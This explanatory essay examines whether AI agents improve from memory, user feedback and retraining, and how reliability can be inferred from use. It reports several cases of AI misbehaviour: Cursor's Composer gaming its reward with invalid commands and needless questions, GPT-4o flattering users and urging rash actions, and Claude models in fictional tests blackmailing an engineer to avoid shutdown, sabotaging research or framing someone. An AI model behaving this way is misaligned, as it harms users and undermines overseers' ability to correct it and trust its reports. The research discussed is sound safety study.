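When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was right. If the agent copied an error, the software saved the copy too, and the agent could copy either one in later tasks. To confirm this, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same cases but replaced its stored answers with correct ones. Its performance improved at once, and when the software saved every attempt, the gap between the agent with corrected answers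 and the agent with its original answers widened as the tasks went on.

An agent that saves its past work as examples to copy can turn a random error into a systematic one. If it misreads an invoice by chance and later copies the saved misreading, it may keep misreading that supplier's invoices.

Deleting bad records helped only when the judge was good. With a language model as judge, deleting records that seemed to lead to poor results cut accuracy on network attacks from 61% to 53%, because the judge sometimes deleted useful examples. The best results relied on an answer key, which stood in for a person checking every attempt.

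Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, though larger models of the time also copied their records. The problem persists with newer methods. *Hippo* found that if an agent keeps adding lessons without revising old ones, it can lose its early gains and end up performing worse than an agent with no memory.

### Learning curves over many tasks

A rising success rate over a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice on the same series, once with its memory and once with a fresh start on every task. They express the benefit of memory as a share of the possible improvement:

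gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, the gain is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, someone reorganizes the database, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

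The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, had an average gain of 25%. Its learning curves varied a great deal between tasks:

- **Sales forecasting:** The score rose by the third task and then held steady.
- **Radio monitoring:** The advantage of memory built up gradually as the agent mapped the channels in use.
- **Database questions:** Memory mainly prevented complete failures, which were frequent without it.
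- **Programming, disease studies and poker:** The curves with and without memory nearly overlapped.

Some of the agents that learned did so within a few tasks and stopped improving well short of the maximum. Many also kept early beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong.

ACE did poorly here. With GPT-5.4, it gained 9% and cost $63 per run, while keeping the plain history in context gained 20% and cost $18. Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, matched plain history with the same model, so Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems.

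*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same over longer series of 100 tasks in fields such as law, finance and health care. In the three fields where all the methods were compared, two models averaged 0.47 out of 1 when they started each task afresh, 0.59 when they kept their earlier work and the feedback on it, and 0.58 when they also maintained a library of written skills. The library helped on tasks with fixed procedures and exact answers but often hurt performance on open-ended ones, perhaps because agents stuck too closely to earlier solutions. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less.

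More experience doesn't necessarily bring larger gains. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing*, Wu and You (2026) had an agent write programs to draw 668 characters. Its notes grew substantially, but they raised its first-attempt success rate by only 4.6 percentage points.

Gains of that size are hard to distinguish from noise. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether a small programming agent did better when reminded of its last finding as older text dropped out of its context. After 48 tasks, the agent had solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it. After 98 tasks, it had solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. Simply rerunning a task changed the outcome about one time in five.

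*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work, with 120 professional assignments of five stages each. The best system tested, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed only 48% of the stages, even with feedback and a second try. But the study didn't include a comparison where the agent's notes were erased between assignments, so the score reflects the difficulty of the work rather than how much the agent learned.

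### People and agents learning the same games

Few studies put people through the same series of tasks. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared models with eight people on word-based games and found that the models improved more slowly and less steadily. In Li and colleagues' newer, larger study, 21 to 30 college students played each game. They were paid for taking part, and the highest scorers earned a bonus.

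| Player | Best score | Average score | Change from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84 | 54 | +22 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 82 | 62 | +27 |
| Average student | 44 | 31 | +10 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the top students had a higher peak performance than any agent. This comparison favors people because it uses the best of more than twenty students in each game, while the agent's figure is an average of three runs. The agent started better than the average student and improved more than twice as much. A strong agent can therefore learn unfamiliar rules faster than a typical beginner, at least over a handful of rounds.

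However, it did so with its earlier rounds still in the session. The researchers had turned off Claude Code's automatic notes, so the result is only weak evidence about whether lessons carry over from one session to the next. Ten rounds is also a short period of practice compared with the three years over which North Carolina's teenage drivers kept improving.

Students seemed more willing than agents to change strategy. In a comparison with six other setups that used Opus 5, the top three students followed a drop in score with a new personal best 33% of the time, against 22% for the agents. Agents more often repeated a strategy that only partly worked. Some agents learned much more slowly when the characters or menus changed between rounds, even though the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per round in unchanging games and 2.2 in changing ones, while Opus 5's gain fell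 only from 4.1 to 3.5.

### Memory in current products

Claude Code and OpenAI's Frontier both let agents keep notes. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that in products such as Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) and OpenAI's Codex, the developer supplies the procedures for memory, but the agent can choose what to keep. The agent can therefore lose a lesson by not writing it down.

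*PRECEPT* (2026) found that fixing a security flaw did little to stop programming agents from introducing the same type of flaw in a new session. The agents fixed 86% of the flaws in the study, but they later introduced the same type 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% if they had never fixed one. Even when the researchers turned on the agents' memory features, no agent recorded the fix.

When the researchers asked for a note, the agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases. The notes worked as well as keeping the fix in context, which had cut repeat flaws by about 20 percentage points on closely related tasks. Neither helped on other tasks where the same type of flaw could occur. The agents had apparently learned to fix one kind of program but not the general principle.

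A report from one real software project is more encouraging. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) tracked nine types of error after a rule was added against each, and counted no recurrences in 74 chances. But those chances came from only about ten work sessions, because each session was counted once for every rule then in force. The project also had no comparison without the rules, so some of the errors might not have come back even without them.

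### Cleaner feedback than an office can give

The main objection to these gains is that agents are told how they did on benchmarks. In one set of experiments in *Use and Disuse* (2026), agents learned after every prediction whether it was right and what the correct answer was. An agent working in an accounts office usually gets no feedback, which can mean either that an entry was right or that nobody checked it.

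Even a reliable verdict is much less useful than a correction. When *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave an agent only the verdict on a failed task, it let the agent record what to avoid but not what to do instead, because the agent couldn't verify the alternative. The quality of feedback can also matter a lot. The driving agent in Xiong and colleagues' study succeeded 51% of the time when its records were chosen using an answer key and 37% when a language model chose them, which was worse than saving nothing.

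Some recent results suggest that strong models can manage with less feedback. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra kept notes while it practiced robot tasks. On some of them, its average score in the last five attempts was 71 without notes from its own practice, 90 with notes but no official results, and 98 with both. On tasks that needed high precision, such as inserting pegs, it succeeded 52.5% of the time whether or not it saw the results. However, a robot's surroundings also provide feedback, because a peg that misses its hole is visible at once, while a wrong date in a ledger looks like any other date.

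*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) deliberately reversed some of the verdicts its memory system received. Performance declined gradually, and with 10% of verdicts reversed, the system still beat the best rival memory system. But the false verdicts were random, so the correct ones could outweigh them. If an agent and its judge both read British dates month-first, the judge would approve the same error every time, and more of its feedback would reinforce the mistake.

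The supplier's monthly statement would be a better check, but it may arrive weeks after the first wrong entry, and by then the agent could have copied that entry many times. Someone would have to correct the stored examples as well as the ledger.

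## Products retrained on what their users do

An agent's notes help only the customer who keeps them, whereas retraining a model on what its users do changes it for everyone. Most developers gather usage data for months before each release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can ship a retrained model several times a day, so its products come closer than most to learning on the job.

### A reward for every accepted suggestion

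Cursor Tab, the tool that Patel singled out, shows each edit it predicts as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on these choices through reinforcement learning (RL). In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

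0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favors showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Multiplying these rewards by four-thirds gives the scores that Kalai and colleagues recommended for a confidence threshold of 25%, with the programmer doing the grading.

This kind of training needs data from the current version of the model, because it works by strengthening or weakening the model's own recent behavior. Cursor therefore has to ship each new version and watch how users respond before training it further. In September 2025, one round took an hour and a half to two hours.

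The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49. So the model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. This reduces errors, but it doesn't mean the model can now predict edits it used to get wrong.

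Cursor also retrains Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and ships it if the results are good. Each update needs a large batch of rewards because they are noisy.

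Cursor measured the gains with an A/B test, which gives users different versions at the same time. With the retrained Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives neither the starting rates nor the margins of error. Still, an A/B test is better evidence than an error count that falls over time, because a change in the users or their work would affect both groups.

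Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure of its quality than whether the user accepted it, because a programmer who finds a bug an hour later will remove the edit. Rewarding edits that stay is a small step toward the rewards from real consequences that Silver and Sutton want.

### How Composer gamed its reward

A model "reward hacks" when training reinforces behavior that scores well without doing what the developer wanted. Cursor disclosed two cases.

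Cursor's model Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid command, so Composer avoided a negative reward when it wrote an invalid command on a task it was likely to fail. Training reinforced such commands until Cursor began to count them as failures.

In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and a question contained no edit to penalize. Composer edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

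In both cases, avoiding the task scored better than attempting it and failing. Cursor Tab also gets zero for showing nothing, which makes sense because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug loses time when it responds with an unnecessary question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is a bigger risk with real users than in simulations, but also harder to get away with, because users are trying to get work done. They write that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". Their argument is persuasive for broken commands and needless questions, which get in a user's way. But if an agent writes code that looks fine and contains a security hole, the user may keep the edit for years, and the agent will be rewarded as if it had succeeded.

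It is hard to tell from outside evidence how much the users' feedback contributes. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index of programming agents when those two ran at their lower reasoning settings. In its fast mode, Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. But Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic programming tasks as Composer 2, which could account for much of its performance. Training on those tasks also led to unexpected reward hacking, so the problem isn't unique to training on users' feedback.

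### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's follow-up three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, described what had changed in training.

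OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't report training the same model without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

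The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings and by which answers users prefer, so if training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, flattery would also have raised its test score.

Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over their impressions and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

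The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and users' comments that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Waymo, by comparison, needed eight weeks to correct its cars. Restoring a saved release also removes the fault entirely, but an employer can't undo a bookkeeper's bad habit that way.

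Cursor's short cycle would make a quick reversal easy too. But the best warning about GPT-4o came from people who had spent a lot of time with the new version, and a five-hour cycle leaves little time for that.

### Errors that approval does not register

Training on approval reduces the errors that make people disapprove. It has no direct effect on errors they don't notice, and it can increase those errors if people like the behavior that causes them.

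Suppose an AI assistant enters 1,000 invoices a month, and clerks approve or reject each response. It gets the total wrong on 100 invoices, and the clerks see this at once because the ledger doesn't balance. On another 100 invoices, the right tax code is unclear. The assistant asks a clerk about 80 of these and guesses on the other 20. Ten of the guesses are wrong, and nobody notices until an audit.

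The clerks approve every entry that looks right, including every guess, but only half of the assistant's questions, because they find questions annoying. The developer retrains the model on these responses, which cuts the wrong totals to 20. The table compares what happens if the retraining doesn't change how the assistant handles tax codes with what happens if it teaches the assistant to guess every time. In both cases, a wrong total is assumed to cost $1 to fix and a wrong tax code $20.

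| | Before | Totals improve | Totals improve and guessing spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong tax codes | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| All errors | 110 | 30 | 70 |
| Approval | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| Cost of errors | $300 | $220 | $1,020 |

The assistant with the highest approval also has the highest total cost from errors. It makes fewer errors than it did before retraining, so a manager who counted every error but didn't know what each kind costs could still miss the problem.

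Composer's reward had the opposite flaw, since it encouraged too many questions rather than too few. In both cases, how often the model asked instead of acting depended on what the reward happened to measure.

One remedy is to audit a random sample of entries and include the results in the reward. Suppose an approved response scores 1 point, an unapproved one scores 0, and one the auditor finds to be wrong scores −k instead. If the auditor checks a share q of the entries, a guess scores 1 − 0.5q(1 + k) on average, while a question scores 0.5. Asking scores higher when q(1 + k) is greater than 1. If the auditor checks one entry in ten, the penalty k must be more than 9 points.

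People respond to approval too. A bookkeeper whose manager dislikes questions will probably learn to guess instead of asking. But she may know that she is guessing and worry about the audit. Her habit also affects only one office, while the same habit in a retrained model affects every customer.

### What retraining can erase

An update can also damage abilities unrelated to the feedback, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because a neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. When a developer trains it on legal documents, the weights change to improve its legal answers, and those changes may make its Spanish worse.

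*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on legal or medical data changed seven open models. It compared each model with its original on 28 existing benchmarks, adapted to cover skills such as following a conversation and citing sources as well as knowledge. After legal training, one model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on the usual tests of knowledge and 0.7% higher on those of following instructions. But its score for working in other languages fell by 16.4%, whereas a bookkeeper who studies tax law for a month doesn't become noticeably worse at Spanish.

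How much the models forgot depended heavily on the training method. In a matched comparison, their scores fell by about 13% on average when they learned to imitate example answers, but by under 3% when they learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Adding a round of the second method after the first recovered some of the losses. Some of the measured changes, such as shorter answers, may suit certain customers, so these averages don't translate directly into error rates.

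Larger models didn't consistently forget less, and mixing in general training data didn't reliably help. Thede and colleagues also tried limiting how much the weights could change and blending the new weights with the old ones. Both methods reduced forgetting, but the models learned less about law. Sutton may be right that forgetting can be solved, but these common methods don't solve it.

An average can hide forgetting even on a single test. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the questions a model got right before an update and wrong afterward separately from those it got wrong before and right afterward, and corrects both counts for lucky guesses. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and an update fixes 80 errors but introduces 50, its score rises from 70% to 73%, but a customer whose work resembles the 50 newly missed questions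 will see only the regression.

Errors also don't always stay fixed. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested saved versions of models from different points in training and found that they often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers to the same question. A user of a product that changes every few hours could see an error disappear and return within a week.

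*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that each update to a model can erode the results of earlier updates. It also describes research in which part of the apparent loss was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task. Keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed during training largely prevented this.

### Whether a correction carries over

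A developer who has trained away an error still needs to know whether the correction works in situations outside the training data. Anthropic studied this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in tests that used fictional scenarios. In one, an agent about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer to prevent the shutdown. In others, the agent could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

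*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across the three tests after being retrained on several kinds of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with reasons for the right action | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
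| The same kind, but more of them | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Misbehavior fell surprisingly little, by less than a third, when the researchers showed the model about 10,000 examples of an assistant doing the right thing in very similar situations. The examples worked much better when the assistant explained its ethical reasoning.

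Even so, training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits of the model. It may even have made the model's faults harder to find, because a test is much less useful as a warning once the developer has trained on similar cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got such training before its release, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

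The advice examples generalized better. In them, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, whereas in the tests the model itself had to act. The model trained on these examples did best in an audit, even though it was trained on the least text. Its result depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

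Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than only demonstrating good behavior, and that doing both works best. Reasons probably aren't the whole explanation, because the larger set of test-like examples also gave reasons and still didn't help in the audits. Variety seems to matter too. Anthropic had trained the Claude 4 models for safety almost entirely on chats without tools, and the behavior they learned didn't fully carry over when they worked as agents. Teenagers who practiced with a parent beside them had a similar problem when they began to drive alone.

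Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer more evidence that examples alone don't determine what a model learns. They trained two models on documents about different written principles, then trained both on the same examples of good behavior. The models learned different values.

Anthropic also cut blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. OpenAI had less success with a related method. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose the right action. The model did better than one without the extra training on multiple-choice questions similar to those documents, but no better on more realistic tests of agents. In most of the chat tests, documents about AI systems behaving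 badly helped about as much as documents about AI systems behaving well. OpenAI used a single set of documents and left out its usual safety training, so the two companies' results don't directly contradict each other.

Some corrections do carry over well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents worked against several benchmarks at once, which may have steered them away from fixes that suited only one. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, whereas GPT-4o's flattery reached users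 because OpenAI wasn't measuring it.

In December, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also worries that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor what happens inside the model, which could reveal some errors that neither users nor reviewers would see in its answers.

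## How much reliability can be inferred from use

Suppose an invoice assistant has entered 10,000 invoices and nobody has found an error. Its manager might conclude that it is reliable. The manager of a less successful assistant might expect it to become reliable because the developer fixes each error that users report. These two inferences need different mathematics. They also conflict, because a clean record counts fully as evidence only while the system stays the same, and every fix changes the system.

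### What 10,000 clean uses show

If an assistant gets each invoice wrong with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

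p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Medical researchers use the rule of three when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. By the same rule, a manager who has seen 10,000 invoices processed without an error can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. A firm that processes 100,000 invoices a month could still get 30 of them wrong.

The rule applies only to errors that someone would have noticed. For drug trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If clerks catch only a share d of the assistant's errors, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (nd). If they catch one error in ten, 10,000 invoices with no detected errors show only that the error rate is below 0.3%.

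The limit also applies only to the average error rate across the mix of invoices that arrived. If just ten of the 10,000 came from a certain kind of supplier, ten correct entries are still consistent with an error rate of up to 26% on that supplier type.

### Millions of miles without a death

Rare failures require enormous amounts of clean use. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They used the rule of three in its exact form:

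n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

More demanding claims need far more driving:

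| What the driving should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. Waymo's fleet now drives four million miles a week. At that rate it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than fifty years.

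However, a fleet's software doesn't stay the same for 16 months. Waymo replaced the release behind its school-bus recall after about two months. *Driving to Safety* assumes a constant failure rate. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), that assumption may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. Koopman objects that most of the miles in Waymo's crash record come from older releases, and that objection applies here too.

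### How long a clean run will last

A manager may care less about the error rate than about how long the good run will continue. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this for someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

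The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For the invoice assistant, 10,000 clean entries would give a 50% chance that the next 10,000 are also clean, and a 95% chance that about the next 530 are.

Littlewood and Strigini were worried about aircraft, whose critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. With testing alone, engineers would need a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion. Engineers can also start from other evidence, such as a simple design or the record of similar products. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a thousand hours of testing could support a claim about a million hours only if the engineers essentially believed it already. Littlewood and Strigini admit that how to represent having no prior opinion is debatable, but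 no choice makes up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

Short periods of failure-free use are much better at ruling out gross faults. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in ten million flights, while the other 10% have a flaw that the safety analysis missed and crash once in a hundred flights. A passenger on a brand-new model then faces about a one in a thousand risk of a crash, nearly all of it because the analysis may have missed a flaw.

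Suppose the model then completes 500 flights safely. A flawed model would manage that less than 1% of the time, so the passenger's risk falls to about one in 135,000. If flawed models instead crashed once in 100,000 flights, they would almost always complete 500 safely, and the clean record would be very weak evidence that the model wasn't flawed. Similarly, a month's trial can show that an assistant isn't hopeless at invoices, but not that it makes only one serious error a year.

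### When engineers fix what fails

Reliability growth is a fall in a system's failure rate as people find faults in use and remove them. In the early 1960s, James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failures of equipment such as aircraft generators against its total running time. On logarithmic scales, the average failure rate since the start of testing fell along a roughly straight line:

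average rate after T hours = K × T^(−α)

In Duane's model, K sets the starting level and α sets the speed of improvement. The model is the power law of practice without its floor, but the engineers do the learning, and the curve stops falling when they stop making changes. *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* covers how to use the model to plan and monitor reliability growth programs.

The current failure rate is lower than the average because the average includes the early period, when failures were more frequent. The current rate equals (1 − α) times the average. Suppose a machine fails ten times in its first 1,000 hours and α is 0.4. By 10,000 hours it will have failed about 40 times, an average of 4 per 1,000 hours, but its current rate will be about 2.4 per 1,000 hours.

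Duane's curve describes a pattern but doesn't explain it, so extending it assumes that the next year of repairs will go like the last. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar slowdown in software. After 40 failures in tests of a command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure, as estimated by a statistical model, was 289 units of running time. By 130 failures, the system had run nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

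Researchers have applied growth models to learned systems too. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) used them to extrapolate the rate of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. A falling rate is encouraging, but the rate also depends on which routes the company chooses and how readily its drivers intervene.

### A worst case for the faults that remain

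Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) sets an upper limit on a program's future failure rate without extrapolating from its past failures. It assumes that the program starts with N faults and that engineers remove each one the first time it causes a failure.

Take a fault that causes x failures an hour. The chance that it hasn't yet shown itself after T hours, and so is still there, is e^(−xT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

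x × e^(−xT)

If x is large, the fault has almost certainly appeared and gone. If x is tiny, the fault is probably still there but hardly ever matters. The slope of the expression with respect to x is (1 − xT) × e^(−xT), which is zero when x = 1/T. The most troublesome fault is therefore one that appears about once in the time the program has been running, and it contributes 1 ÷ (eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so for all N faults together

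expected failure rate after T hours ≤ N ÷ (eT)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 100 ÷ 27,183, or about one failure every 272 hours. Doubling the hours halves the limit. The following table shows why the middle of the range matters most.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance it survives 10,000 hours | Expected failures per million hours afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
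| Once in 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |
| Once in a million hours | 99% | 1 |

The program reaches the limit only if every fault has the worst possible rate. The rates of real faults vary widely, so Bishop and Bloomfield expect the limit to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. Field data from telephone switches fitted this fairly well. The switches sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the limit required, but did worse at some later points, apparently because installing them at new sites exposed new faults.

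For conventional software, engineers can estimate N, the number of faults, from the length of the program. A neural network has no comparable count, because its errors are not located in separate lines of code. Misreading British dates could count as one fault or as one for each supplier. The number matters because Bishop and Bloomfield note that with infinitely many infinitely small faults, finding and fixing them would never lower the failure rate. A model used in an endless variety of rare situations may be closer to that extreme than a telephone switch is.

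### Why the last faults are hardly worth fixing

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published data on faults in large systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some of these systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault has a 99.98% chance of causing no error in 10,000 hours of use.

Common faults are found first, so each repair tends to remove a rarer fault than the one before. Even a hundred of Adams's 5,000-year faults would together cause only one failure in 50 years on a single machine, so removing one of them barely helps that machine's user. But a vendor with 10,000 customers would see about 200 such failures a year and have good reason to keep making repairs.

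Each repair can also break something. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off, because a further fix is as likely to do harm as good. They add that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that running the software for a long time afterward seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

### What retraining does to the assumptions

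Bishop and Bloomfield's limit depends on four assumptions about how people find and fix faults. A retrained model can break each of them:

| Assumption | How a retrained model can break it |
|---|---|
| Someone notices each failure | Users approve of the error, as many did of GPT-4o's flattery |
| The fix removes the fault | The model handles the training cases and fails on variants, as KataGo did |
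| The fix adds no faults | Training on legal text makes the model worse in other languages |
| Use stays the same | Customers give a better model harder work |

Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when the assumptions fail in ordinary software. If engineers need to see a fault cause d failures before they can correct it, the limit becomes d times as high. In the example above, needing ten failures would raise the limit from one failure in 272 hours to one in 27. If engineers never correct a fault, however often it appears, because users like the error, the limit no longer applies.

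Estimating reliability from use depends on how failures are recorded as well as on whether they are noticed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should override its planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. The paper shows that a log which counts failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Some failures are also hard to identify. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking.

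Occasional bad fixes raise the limit on the failure rate very little in the long run. A fault introduced by a fix at hour c can contribute at most 1 ÷ (e(T − c)), which soon approaches the figure for the fault it replaced. But this reasoning applies to repairs that each change a small part of a program. Retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for many tasks, so in the worst case every release starts with a new set of faults and the hours of use have to be counted from zero again. If each release could contain 100 faults and lasted 500 hours, the guaranteed limit would never get better than one failure in about 14 hours, however many years the product had been on the market.

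That is a worst case, and most releases keep most of what the last one could do. A change in use has a milder effect in Bishop and Bloomfield's model. The failure rate rises when people start using the software in a new way, then falls as that use accumulates. The same should hold for an agent that a firm moves from ten-minute tasks to half-hour ones, if someone keeps correcting its errors and the firm doesn't move it to longer tasks again before the failure rate has fallen.

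### How much evidence survives a change

Treating each release as a complete stranger would waste a great deal of evidence. One approach is to judge the developer by its earlier releases. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. Someone with no earlier opinion should put the chance of another success at

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For a vendor whose last ten releases were all good, this gives an 11/12 chance that the next one will be good and about an 8% chance that it will be bad. Littlewood and Strigini think even such estimates are probably optimistic, since the next project may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters.

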